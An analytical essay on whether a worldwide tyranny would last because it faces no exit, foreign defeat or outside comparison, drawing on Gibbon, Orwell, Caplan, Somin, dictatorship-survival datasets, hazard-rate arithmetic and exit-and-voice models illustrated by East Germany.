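# Loss of exit and outside comparison as a reason a worldwide tyranny would last

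## The claim that a worldwide tyranny would last because nothing lay outside it

The idea that a worldwide tyranny would outlast any national one has a long history in political thought. The argument is that much of what weakened past tyrannies came from beyond their borders. People could leave, other states could defeat the regime in war, and its subjects, and sometimes its own officials, could see that people under other governments lived better or more freely. A worldwide tyranny would face none of these pressures, so on this view it might last for centuries or forever.

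Exit, in this debate, means leaving a state's territory and control. It can give refuge to the person who leaves, put pressure on the regime, or both, though a government may be glad to see its critics go. People who stay have voice, which means protest, petition, voting and organised opposition. Foreign defeat means that another state removes a regime by armed force or that the regime collapses after losing a war. Outside comparison happens when subjects or officials see that life under other governments is better or freer. Together, exit, foreign defeat and outside comparison are called the outside pressures.

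"Tyranny" is a looser word than "autocracy" or "totalitarian regime." An autocracy is any government that voters cannot remove through free elections, and many autocracies largely leave private life alone. A totalitarian regime is an autocracy that also tries to control belief, work, association and private life. According to an account Yascha Mounk published, the political scientist Juan Linz did much to draw this distinction. Linz had lived under Franco, whose Spain was clearly not a democracy but differed considerably from Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union. The distinction matters because the most careful version of the argument applies mainly to totalitarian regimes. A world government is a single authority with its own power to make law for, and use force on, every person on earth.

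### Gibbon's Rome and Orwell's superstates

Edward Gibbon (1776), in *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire in the Age of the Antonines*, the third chapter of his *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, gave two reasons why the subjects of Rome's bad emperors were more wretched than the victims of tyrants elsewhere. Educated Romans knew that their ancestors had governed themselves, and they had nowhere to go. The empire "filled the world", so when one man controlled it, the world became "a safe and dreary prison for his enemies". A senator out of favour could await his fate in Rome or on some barren island. Beyond the frontier lay only ocean, desert, tribes whose language he did not speak, and dependent kings who would hand him over to earn the emperor's protection.

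Gibbon contrasted the Roman empire with the Europe of his own day, which had many independent states with similar religion, languages and manners. He thought this was good for liberty. A fugitive from a tyrant could find safety abroad, make a new career there, complain freely and perhaps take revenge. The tyrant was also restrained by the example of other rulers, their criticism, the advice of his allies and his own fear of his enemies. Liberty Fund's *Edward Gibbon gloomily observed that in a unified empire like the Roman* connects the passage to a later economic argument in E. L. Jones's *The European Miracle*. Jones argued that people moved away from despotic laws, which put pressure on rival European states to compete for labour and capital.

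Rome was never the only government within reach, but in Gibbon's account a fugitive was still lost because the nearby kings depended on the emperor and would not refuse him. A cartel of states (separate governments that agree not to compete, or that help one another control their subjects) could produce the same result without a world government. A refuge also need not be a free country. *Edward Gibbon on the Snowden Affair* (2013), a post on the blog IR Folks from Times Past, made this point about Edward Snowden, the American contractor who leaked secret surveillance files. He got some protection from a government that the post described as unjust but independent.

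The same chapter contains an early form of the argument from comparison. Gibbon describes a Persian courtier who checked that his head was still on his shoulders each time he left the sultan, yet seems to have slept calmly. The courtier's language had no words for any government except absolute monarchy, and the history he knew contained no other kind. The Romans had no freer neighbour to compare themselves with, but they knew Greek philosophy and the history of their own republic. By Gibbon's account, this knowledge made them unhappier but did not make them free.

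George Orwell's version of the claim appears in *1984*, in a forbidden book that the novel attributes to a dissident named Goldstein. The book argues that a ruling group can fall in only four ways: an outside power conquers it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, it lets a strong and discontented middle group form, or it loses the confidence and the will to rule. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 1*, cautions that Orwell probably did not accept every general claim in Goldstein's book, so it is safer to read it as a theory Orwell found worth stating.

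Goldstein's book then rules out two of the dangers facing the novel's rulers, conquest and popular revolt. None of the world's three superstates can conquer another. The masses do not revolt merely because they are oppressed, and as long as they lack "standards of comparison" they never even notice their oppression. The remaining dangers come from within the ruling class. Able, underemployed people could split off, and the rulers themselves could become liberal and sceptical. The Party guards against these dangers by watching its own members day and night.

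Writers who quote Orwell in support of the claim tend to overlook two things. His permanent tyranny is three states rather than one, and their hostility is useful to each because war keeps up morale and uses up surplus goods. Goldstein's book also makes the rulers' mental attitude the deciding factor. Removing conquerors and foreign examples only partly secures the Party's rule, which also depends on the Thought Police, whose efficiency Orwell assumes without explanation.

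### Caplan's argument from succession

Caplan gives the fullest modern version of this claim in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He had posted extracts on the economics site Econlib (2005). The chapter is about totalitarian regimes in the strict sense, which it describes as governments that needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power and used the rest to remake human beings. The main ones did not last long. Caplan asks whether that was inherent in them or an accident, and admits that there are few cases to go on, since the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as roughly one.

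Caplan first rules out misery as the cause of these regimes' collapse. He observes that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Nazi Germany had no serious internal opposition once Hitler was dictator, and only crushing military defeat ended the regime.

The Soviet and Chinese regimes handled succession badly. Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, kept the basic structure but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let some of the victims back into the Party. After Mao, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised farming and moved towards markets. The Soviet leadership tried to stay with reliable veterans of the Stalin years until they grew too old, and in 1985 it chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. In each case a new leader was unwilling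 to keep sacrificing lives and wealth as the old one had.

Caplan thinks the probable reason the successors were softer is that freer countries existed alongside theirs. News of the difference in wealth and happiness leaked in despite the censors. It reached top officials most directly, because they were the most likely to travel, and they stopped believing in their own system. A regime can try to prevent this by shutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, and that may work for a few generations. But a closed totalitarian country also stops borrowing ideas, and its growth becomes very slow. Eventually it falls so far behind that its neighbours can remove the regime at little risk. A totalitarian regime with free rivals must therefore either expose its future leaders to the outside world or fall behind.

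Officials in a world totalitarian state would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. The state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might even help it, because a rule against all change is easier to apply than a rule against only those changes that threaten the regime. Caplan adds that a world split among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would also be more stable than the twentieth century was. The main danger to rulers in that world would be secession, since each new country might liberalise and make the rest look bad.

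This argument is better than its common summary, "nobody could escape", and hardly involves exit. It depends on what a few hundred senior officials believe. Foreign defeat matters mostly as the penalty for isolation, and the argument works even if a regime never loses a war.

The argument has weak points, and Caplan has supplied several himself. In the 2008 chapter, he says that the Politburo could have avoided collapse by considering only hard-line candidates, which means the succession problem had a solution even with the West next door. In 2021, in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he gave a different reason for the softening: revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, but a stable regime attracts cautious, slightly squeamish opportunists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations. That process doesn't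 require a foreign country, so if it explains Gorbachev, a world state would also produce leaders like him.

Nuclear weapons weaken the other half of the dilemma, because a hermit state with a bomb may avoid the fate that the 2008 chapter predicts. Commenting on Orwell in another 2021 post on Econlib, Caplan wrote that no one invades a nuclear power, so the Kims can ignore world opinion however backward North Korea becomes. In the same post he doubted that contact with foreigners would seriously endanger Orwell's Party. Life in Orwell's three states is equally bad, so a foreigner could reveal nothing better, and the doubt is not quite a retraction. He also held that totalitarian regimes keep power chiefly by making people fear external enemies. A world state would have none, and would have to invent some or find enemies at home. The absence of an outside would therefore remove a support of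 tyranny as well as threats to it.

In 2008, Caplan thought technology could protect a regime from internal decay. Better surveillance would add little, he thought, because ordinary dissidents were never the main danger. Brain scans or genetic tests that kept sceptics out of the party would matter far more, as would drugs that kept a leader alive indefinitely. None of these technologies depends on world government.

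In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan put the probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand at 5%. He said he was hazarding a response to a question full of guesswork, and that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours considers the risk "much lower". Its page *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be truly perpetual. But the page describes Caplan's figure as the risk of *perpetual* totalitarianism, while he was estimating the risk of a regime that lasts a thousand years or more, which is a weaker condition. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what is being estimated.

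The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes at length, uses another threshold. He holds that an enforced dystopia can be an existential catastrophe even if it ends, provided that humanity's prospects are mostly gone by then. A tyranny that left those prospects intact would be a dark age, however long it lasted. Neither Caplan nor his critics base their figures on the rate at which regimes have actually fallen, which bears on how much weight to give the 5%.

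### Somin's version: no refuge, no conqueror, no example

Ilya Somin, an American law professor, made a broader case in 2008 on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy and later expanded it in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argued that even if a world government were not tyrannical, its subjects would have nowhere else to go if it became corrupt or adopted bad economic policies. They could still vote if it were democratic, but Somin considers voting a poor substitute for leaving. One vote among billions almost never decides anything, so voters have little reason to inform themselves, while a person choosing where to live makes a choice that counts. He concedes that a world government might open its internal borders and so give people more places to choose between, but they could then escape only a bad province, not the central authority.

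Somin adds that no rival could overthrow a worldwide totalitarian regime, the way Germany's enemies overthrew Hitler, and no free society could serve as an example, the way the West did for the Soviet bloc. He draws on Caplan here, but he thinks comparison with free societies works partly by making subjects restless, while Caplan thinks it works by influencing leaders. If Somin is right, unrest should follow when ordinary people learn how foreigners live. On Caplan's account, what the public knows may matter little, and the relevant evidence is what future leaders saw abroad.

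Somin also argues that a worldwide tyranny could develop from a freer world government, because totalitarian movements have taken over relatively free societies in a crisis and a small yearly risk adds up. In a Cato Institute essay, he imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and puts the risk over a century at 37%. The correct figure is about 63%, since 37% is the chance of avoiding dictatorship for all hundred years (0.99^100). The error makes his argument look weaker than it is, though the 1% is only an illustration. His actual guess is that, given a world government, the probability of global totalitarianism within a century or two is "far less than" 50%.

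The later essay extends the warning to strong global governance short of a world state, arguing that powerful central institutions tend to become a world state in all but name. Yet Somin approves of the Montreal Protocol, which curbed pollution that damages the ozone layer, and of the World Trade Organization, which he says operates without creating an incipient world government. He seems to distinguish good cases from bad ones by whether the body serves interests that states broadly share or needs coercive authority to bring them into line. That distinction is a reasonable starting point, but it does not settle the case of a body that serves a shared interest and also needs coercion.

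### The claim as four premises

Stripped of its examples, the claim comes to this:

1. Outside pressures ended past tyrannies.
2. A world-level regime would face none of them.
3. Nothing internal would replace them.
4. A given institution, such as an international body that enforces a ban on building advanced AI, would create that condition.

Premises 1 to 3 concern persistence, or how long a tyranny lasts once it exists, rather than onset, or how likely one is to arise. People who confuse the two end up arguing about different questions. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people better against a totalitarian one than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, and that the danger was its later decay with no free world left outside it. Both could be right. If a world government halved the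 chance that a global tyranny arose but made such a tyranny last ten times as long, the expected number of years under tyranny would be five times as high. Caplan's 5% combines the two quantities, so the same figure could come from a likely but fragile tyranny or an unlikely but durable one.

Premise 1 is hard to test because the cause of a regime's fall is not always as easy to classify as it is in Hitler's case. No army removed Gorbachev's government, so a list of how autocracies ended would naturally put the Soviet collapse under internal causes, although on Caplan's account an outside cause lay behind the internal one. Counts of final events will therefore tend to understate the effect of outside comparison. But since every twentieth-century regime had freer neighbours, one can also overstate the effect by crediting them with any collapse.

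The argument depends mostly on premise 3, as a simple calculation shows. A regime's hazard rate is the chance that, if it is still standing, it will end in the coming year. As an illustration, a regime with a steady hazard rate of 2% has an expected life of about 50 years. If outside pressures account for half of that rate, removing them lowers it to 1% and doubles the expected life to about 100 years. That is much worse for the people under the regime, but it is far from permanent, since at a steady 1% the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of lasting that long, the hazard rate would have to stay near 0.07%.

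A defender of the claim has two good answers. The risk of collapse need not be constant, and a regime that has survived its first decades may be much safer than a new one. The risks from outside and inside may also be linked. If foreign examples turn officials into reformers, as Caplan argues, removing those examples also lowers the chance of collapse from within. Either answer might rescue the argument, but each needs its own evidence.

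The premises also leave open whether the leader, the regime (the group and the rules through which he governs), or autocracy as a form of government is supposed to last. Each can fall while the next survives. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 38 years after Stalin died. The Chinese Communist Party outlived Mao and gave up much of his totalitarianism but remained autocratic. Gibbon records four Roman rulers killed within eighteen months, yet rule by emperors continued. So evidence that leaders often fall from internal causes does little to weaken the claim if new autocrats replace them. But the claim about Caplan's totalitarian state also requires each generation of rulers to stay as committed as the last, which Stalin's and Mao's successors did not.

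On premise 4, the pressures depend on different things in the outside world. Refuge requires one independent government, free or unfree, that is willing to refuse a tyrant's demand for a fugitive. Defeat requires a rival with enough force and a reason to use it. Comparison requires a visibly better place and some way for news of it to arrive. An institution could weaken one of these without affecting the others, and it would have to remove all of them, everywhere, to produce the condition that Gibbon, Caplan and Somin describe. Critics of a worldwide ban on advanced AI, among them Matthew Barnett, Nora Belrose and Peter Thiel, now rely on this premise when they warn that enforcing the ban could lead to a lasting global tyranny. Their case therefore depends on what the enforcing body would control and how much would remain outside its control.

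## How dictatorships have ended, and how many fell to outside pressure

In political scientists' counts of how dictators lost power after the Second World War, foreign armies account for only a small share of cases. Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell. To focus on rulers who most plausibly left against their will, he excluded those who died naturally or left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession.

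| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik uses "coup" for a forced removal by any insider, whether or not soldiers take part, so Brezhnev's ousting of Khrushchev in 1964 counts as one. Coups are still the most common type of exit when he excludes leaders who lasted less than a year. Other datasets show a similar pattern, though their totals vary with the definition of a coup. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis, cites one dataset in which coups make up more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015, and another that lists 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* covers more than 2,000 regimes of all kinds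 since 1789. The most common endings were coups and changes of system that the rulers themselves guided.

If "outside pressure" means another state's army, it did not end most dictators' rule, though Svolik's 5% may be too low for two reasons. His count begins just after the Allies had destroyed the governments of Germany, Italy and Japan, so it leaves those cases out. He also assigns each leader's fall a single cause, so a coup that an officer mounts because a foreign patron has cut off aid is counted as the work of insiders.

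### Leaders, regimes and autocracy as a system

A dictator can fall while his dictatorship carries on. When Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over and governed Egypt by the same basic rules. When protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, clerics replaced the monarchy with a different autocracy. Zine Ben Ali's flight from Tunisia in 2011 led to democracy. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) open *New Data Set* with these cases because earlier research often treated all three outcomes as the same event.

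"Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions" defines a regime by the rules, written or not, that decide which group leaders come from and who influences policy. A coup that replaces one member of the ruling circle with another changes only the leader, but a coup that brings in officers from a different ethnic group ends the regime if the country's politics is divided along ethnic lines. The paper counts 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. About 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended were replaced by another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

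Coups dominate Svolik's count of rulers but not counts of regimes, because many coups remove a ruler and leave his regime standing, and because Svolik's figures exclude rulers who lost a vote. About a third of autocracies ended with a coup and about a quarter with an election, according to *Paths to Power*, political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse's review in Majalla of *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), which uses the same 280 regimes.

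How long a tyranny lasts depends on whether one counts the dictator, the regime, or the whole unbroken period of autocracy. Dictators lasted about seven years on average before someone ousted them, and the median regime lasted 14 years. For unbroken autocracy, whoever ruled, Geddes and colleagues report medians of 28 and 23 years from two other datasets. These last figures should matter most to someone who fears permanent tyranny, since a world that passed from one dictator's regime to another's would be no freer.

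Foreign defeat seems to account for an even smaller share of regime collapses than of leaders' falls. In a note, Geddes and colleagues name three collapses that foreign occupation caused: the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. Of their dictatorships, 54 were still in power in 2010 and about 226 had ended, so the three make up a little over 1% of those that ended. That is a minimum, because they count separately the cases in which foreign troops joined domestic opponents to oust a regime. The three exclude Vietnam's overthrow of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979, presumably because Cambodian rebels fought alongside the Vietnamese army. Svolik's 5% is a reasonable working figure for the share of falls directly caused by foreign powers.

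### What the loss of the outside would do to a regime's life

Geddes and colleagues found that dictatorships have a median life of 14 years. If a regime's chance of ending (its hazard rate) is the same every year, that median implies a rate of just under 5%, so 5% is a fair round number for a typical dictatorship. At 5%, a regime lasts 20 years on average (1/0.05), and 0.6% of such regimes survive a century (0.95^100).

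If foreign armies cause one-twentieth of all endings, removing the outside world lowers the hazard from 5% to 4.75%, which makes almost no difference. The table also shows the effect if losing the outside world reduces the internal risk from coups, protest, elections and reform.

| What the loss of the outside removes | Hazard per year | Average life | Survive a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 20 years | 0.6% |
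| Foreign removals only | 4.75% | 21 years | 0.8% |
| Foreign removals and half the internal risk | 2.4% | 42 years | 9% |
| Foreign removals and all but 1% of the internal risk | 1% | 100 years | 37% |

The claim that a world tyranny would last therefore depends on outside pressure acting through internal events. The bottom row would hold only if having no outside world removed nearly four-fifths of the risk that a regime faces from its own people and officials.

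Removing outside pressure probably would not make ordinary dictatorships last, because the most common threat to a dictator comes from his own allies. Svolik argues that no dictator controls enough force to rule alone, so he needs allies, but he would also like to gain power at their expense. No court can make him keep his bargain with them, so their only effective deterrent is the threat to replace him. The dictator and his allies deal with one another in secret and settle disputes by violence, so misjudgements turn into coups. A world dictator would also need generals, police chiefs and provincial governors, and no independent authority could enforce his promises to them.

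This mechanism fails when a dictator accumulates so much power that his allies can no longer threaten him, an exception that matters more for a tyranny than for an ordinary junta. Svolik calls such dictators established autocrats and observes that they usually leave office for reasons unrelated to their inner circle. Saddam Hussein fell to a foreign occupier, Muammar Qaddafi fell to a popular uprising, and Joseph Stalin died of a stroke. A world without foreign states would have no foreign occupiers, but its dictators could still face uprisings and would still die. In *Why Dictatorships Fall*, a chapter of *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) find that the death of a dictator who has concentrated great power in his own hands is especially likely to set off a crisis for the regime.

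### Outside influence that the counts record as internal

The end of the Cold War is the best evidence that foreign governments affect a dictator's risk of being ousted from within, because the great powers changed their behaviour towards many dictatorships at about the same time. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, extends Svolik's data to 2012. Coups accounted for as much as half of all ousters of autocrats in the 1960s and 1970s, but later for less than 10%. The share ousted by revolts rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War, and to a quarter in 2010–2012. In a companion piece, *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, they write that changed Western aims after the Cold War almost certainly helped to reduce the share of coups. If so, foreign policy had a large effect on events that every dataset codes as domestic.

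Outside influence has also kept dictatorships in power. Haggard and Kaufman (2016), in *Democratization During the Third Wave*, argue that military and one-party dictatorships had drawn support from the rivalry between the great powers, and that its decline led indirectly to their transitions. Geddes and colleagues likewise attribute the Cold War peak in military regimes to American and Soviet backing. Syria is a more recent example. Geddes and colleagues described its regime in their 2014 article as "falling as we write", but it lasted until December 2024. Russian and Iranian forces fought for it during much of that time, and it fell when those allies did not rescue it again. A worldwide tyranny would have neither foreign patrons nor foreign enemies, and no one has measured whether, across all dictatorships, patrons have prolonged rule more than enemies have shortened it.

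Rulers also benefit from being able to leave. Geddes and colleagues call a dictatorship personalist when one man controls policy and appointments. They find that 69% of the leaders of such regimes suffer exile, prison or death straight after losing power, compared with 37% in regimes run by a dominant party. Leaders who expect this are reluctant to negotiate, and the researchers suggest that an outside government trying to end such a regime would probably need to offer its leader safe exile. Ben Ali could flee abroad, but a world dictator would have nowhere to go and so would have more reason to fight on. This is one way the absence of an outside could lengthen a tyranny, even if no foreign army had ever threatened it.

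The way a dictatorship ends also affects what follows it. Geddes and colleagues group foreign invasions with coups, uprisings and insurgencies as coerced endings. Fewer than one in five of these produced democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of uncoerced endings, meaning elections and rule changes made by insiders. The comparison does not control for the kind of country or regime, and regimes that agree to hold elections were probably easier to democratise anyway. Still, it suggests that armed removal is a poor measure of how much the outside world did to end autocracy as a system.

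### Somin's sum, run in both directions

The same arithmetic applies to the onset of a tyranny. In his Cato Institute essay, Somin imagined a 1% yearly risk of dictatorship, which comes to 63% over a century, not the 37% he gave. But a dictatorship with a 1% chance of ending each year also has a 63% chance of ending within a century.

If the yearly chances of falling into dictatorship and of getting out both stay constant, the share of time the world would spend under dictatorship in the long run is the first chance divided by the sum of the two. With a 1% chance of falling in and a 5% chance of getting out, that share is about 17%. Removing only the exits caused directly by outside pressure lowers the chance of getting out to 4.75%, and the share is still about 17%. If the chance of getting out were 1%, the world would spend half its time under dictatorship.

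These shares assume that a free government replaces a fallen dictatorship, which has happened less than half the time. Using the longer of the two median spells of unbroken autocracy, 28 years, gives a yearly chance of escape of about 2.5% and raises the share to 29%. All the shares rest on Somin's invented 1%, so they show how much depends on persistence but cannot be used as forecasts.

### The totalitarian cases

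Averages over 280 regimes may not describe the kind of regime that Caplan and Somin fear. According to Geddes and colleagues, about 13% of military regimes fail each year, against about 2% of monarchies. Suppose a world begins with equal numbers of each. After 30 years, fewer than 2% of the military regimes and about 55% of the monarchies would remain, and the average annual failure rate of the surviving group would have dropped from 7.5% to 2.3%. The average would have dropped because most of the fragile regimes had gone, not because any regime had become safer with age. The safety of old regimes therefore does not show that a new world tyranny would become safe if it survived its first decades. Its safety would depend on what kind of regime it was.

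Somin calls rival, relatively free societies the greatest historical threat to the longevity of totalitarian regimes. Few cases exist to test this claim. This section covers six, though historians dispute whether one of them, Fascist Italy, was totalitarian in practice, since the king, the army and the Church kept some independence.

| Regime | How it ended or softened | Outside pressure that acted |
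|---|---|---|
| Fascist Italy, 1922–1943 | After the Allies landed in Sicily, senior Fascists voted against Mussolini and the king had him arrested; a German-backed rump state lasted until 1945 | Foreign defeat, partly through insiders |
| Nazi Germany, 1933–1945 | Allied armies conquered and occupied the country | Foreign defeat |
| Soviet Union, 1917–1991 | Terror eased after Stalin died in 1953; reforms begun in 1985 ran out of control and the state broke up | Comparison, on Caplan's account |
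| China under Mao, 1949–1976 | Mao died; Deng Xiaoping freed much of the economy; the Party still rules | Perhaps comparison, through the leaders |
| Khmer Rouge, 1975–1979 | Vietnam invaded and installed another communist government | Foreign defeat |
| North Korea, from 1948 | Neither ended nor softened much; power has passed twice from father to son | None has sufficed |

Foreign armies ended three of the six, a far higher share than Svolik's 5%, which supports the claim. But Germany and Italy fell in the same war, so the three endings come from two wars. The Khmer Rouge fell to Vietnam, which was not a free country, and any strong rival with a reason to invade could have overthrown them. Their fall is therefore not evidence about the power of free societies in particular. It does help the argument in one way, since a single world regime would face no rivals.

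Italy shows how hard it can be to classify the cause of a dictatorship's end. A dataset that recorded only the final event would attribute Mussolini's dismissal to insiders, but they acted because the country was losing a war. They could do so because the king still had the authority to dismiss him. Hitler had left no comparable authority in place in Germany, and the regime fought until the Allies had occupied the country.

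Both kinds of count mostly miss the two largest cases. Stalin and Mao died naturally, so neither is among Svolik's 303, and their parties stayed in charge, so by Geddes and colleagues' definition no regime ended. Yet the retreat from totalitarian rule began with those deaths. Outside comparison may explain the successors' choices, as Caplan argues, but they took power because Stalin and Mao died of old age. The later Soviet collapse also has several plausible causes, and Majalla's review lists economic decay, the leaders' misjudgement of what reform would do, and the withdrawal of international support.

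Communist governments provide a slightly larger sample. Dimitrov, in *Why Communism Did Not Collapse*, counts fifteen, of which ten fell in 1989–1991 and five survived: China, Vietnam, Laos, Cuba and North Korea. As of 2000 their average life was 46.2 years, against 28.5 years for other single-party regimes and about 35 for undemocratic monarchies. The communist average understates how long these regimes can last, because five were still in power. Fifteen regimes averaging 46.2 years make 693 years of rule, and ten collapses give a collapse rate of about 1.4% a year. Including the Khmer Rouge, which the list omits, would raise this rate a little.

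These governments had a yearly hazard of 1.4%, less than a third of the 5% for a typical dictatorship, even though there were richer and freer countries to compare them with and many had hostile armies on their borders. So a tyranny could last very long despite outside pressure. But most of that small risk may have come from abroad. If half of it did, removing that half would bring the hazard to 0.7%, and about half of such regimes would survive a century, though only about one in 1,100 would survive a thousand years. If nearly all of it did, a world regime of this type could last almost indefinitely. The claim that a tyranny would last because it had no outside world is much stronger for disciplined party states than for dictatorships in general.

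The dates of the ten collapses make it hard to say which is right. A steady rate of 1.4% should have scattered them over the decades, but they all came within three years, so they probably had a common cause. Dimitrov argues that communist regimes survive while they keep adapting their institutions, by reforming the economy, bringing possible rivals into the system and giving citizens some way to complain. When they stop adapting, collapse becomes more likely, and leaders' choices and contagion from neighbouring countries decide whether it happens. Contagion and Moscow's decision to stop propping up its allies were outside pressures on Poland or Bulgaria, but they were internal to the Soviet bloc as a whole, where the centre changed course and its dependencies fell one after another. A world tyranny would also have a centre and provinces, and revolt could spread between the provinces without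 any free country to start it. But the Soviet bloc bordered a free country, and in East Germany the collapse began with people leaving for it.

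## Emigration: when leaving weakens a regime and when it helps it

East Germany's government fell within months of a mass flight to the West, but Cuba's has survived repeated mass departures and three times chose to let people leave. Emigration can threaten a regime or relieve pressure on it, depending on who goes, where they settle and how much the rulers needed them.

### Exit and voice as alternatives

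The standard account comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A customer who dislikes a product can buy another brand (exit) or stay and complain (voice), and members of a party, school or state have a similar choice. Hirschman worried that easy exit would weaken voice, because the people who care most and complain best are often the first to leave. Rulers could exploit this by helping their critics leave, which he called a "conspiracy in restraint of voice".

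Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006) presents the argument as a game between a state's leaders and its citizens. The two sides disagree over a policy that can take any value from 0 to 1. Citizens receive that value and leaders receive the rest. If the citizens leave, they get q_C and the leaders get q_L. These payoffs sum to less than 1, so there is always some policy that both sides prefer to the citizens leaving.

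The citizens first decide whether to organise, which lowers their payoff by w. If they don't, the leaders offer exactly q_C, the least that will keep them from leaving. If they do, the two sides bargain and split the gain from staying together equally, which gives a policy of (1 + q_C − q_L)/2. Organising is worthwhile when w is less than (1 − q_C − q_L)/2. A better life abroad raises q_C and so makes citizens less likely to organise, as Hirschman argued in 1970. But citizens who have already organised get better terms when q_C is higher, because leaders must offer more to keep them.

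Some illustrative numbers, with q_L set at 0.1, give results that are not obvious from the algebra.

| Value of leaving to citizens (q_C) | Policy if organising costs 0.3 | Policy if organising costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 (citizens organise) | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When the cost of organising is 0.3, citizens with no exit win a better policy than citizens with a mediocre one, because having nowhere to go drives them to organise. They are still worse off overall, since they are left with only 0.15 after subtracting that cost. When the cost is 0.5, organising is never worthwhile, and citizens without an exit get nothing. Gehlbach mentions a similar pattern in Leonard Schoppa's 2006 work on Japan, where reform was most likely if few people left, so that voice was strong, or if very many did.

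In this model, leaders always gain by making protest harder. Restricting exit lets them offer citizens less, but it also makes citizens more likely to organise. That may be why some dictators crack down on dissent while opening the border. The model assumes that citizens are identical and know everything relevant, so nobody in it ever leaves. It therefore doesn't capture how real governments can let a few troublesome citizens go and keep everyone else.

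### A threat to leave works only on a ruler who needs the people leaving

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) presents a different game, in which a government has already taken something worth 1 from a citizen, such as a civil right or part of her property. She can leave, which is worth E to her, accept the loss, which is worth 0, or protest, which lowers her payoff by c. If she protests, the government either returns what it took or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving and staying. The government values keeping her as a loyal citizen at L.

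Suppose E is 0.3 and c is 0.2. If the government ignores the citizen's protest, it keeps what it took but loses her, for a total of 1. If it gives way, it loses what it took but keeps her, for a total of L, so it will give way only if L is above 1. If L is 0.5, she foresees that protest will fail and leaves at once. If life abroad would be worse for her than submission (E below 0), the government can ignore her however much it values her, because she will stay anyway. The government therefore concedes only when she would otherwise leave and it values her more than what it took.

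In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take anything from its citizens. If it depends on them and they can leave, it takes nothing, so the most powerful citizens never have to protest. Citizens may therefore be silent because they are powerful or because they are helpless. Clark and colleagues warn against inferring from the rarity of protest in China and North Korea that those governments do not depend on their citizens.

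Clark and colleagues conclude that voice achieves nothing without a credible exit, whereas citizens in Gehlbach's model can win concessions by organising even when leaving is worth nothing to them. The difference comes largely from how each game treats protest. In Clark and colleagues' 2017 game, a protest can hurt the government, but giving way does not stop the harm, so the harm never affects the government's decision. A strike that ends only when the government gives way could affect that decision. Clark and colleagues also define exit broadly enough to include working less, moving money and abstaining from a vote, and people could still do some of those things in a country that nobody could physically leave. Their result therefore does not imply that a population behind closed borders is powerless.

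### East Germany

Before August 1961 an East German could travel to East Berlin, cross into the western sectors and become a West German citizen. About 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, out of a population of some 18 million, and roughly half of them were under 25. The government needed them to keep the economy going. Clark and colleagues argue that it had recognised this by 1961, and that the Berlin Wall took away the one credible exit that gave East Germans any influence.

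An open border did not keep East Germany quiet. More than 300,000 people left in 1953, and that June workers revolted in hundreds of towns until Soviet troops stopped them. Emigration and protest were both unusually high that year, which fits badly with the idea that emigration reduces protest.

After the 1953 uprising, open opposition in East Germany stayed weak for 36 years, while Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Poland all had serious revolts or reform movements. Gehlbach, following Hirschman, offers two reasons. First, leaving was more attractive for East Germans than for Poles or Hungarians, because they automatically became citizens in West Germany and kept their language. At least 10,000 a year got there even after the Wall went up. Second, protest was especially dangerous on the front line of the Cold War, and East German dissidents had no equivalent of the Polish Catholic Church to shelter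 them. Both reasons would lead to weak opposition, so its weakness cannot show how much each one mattered.

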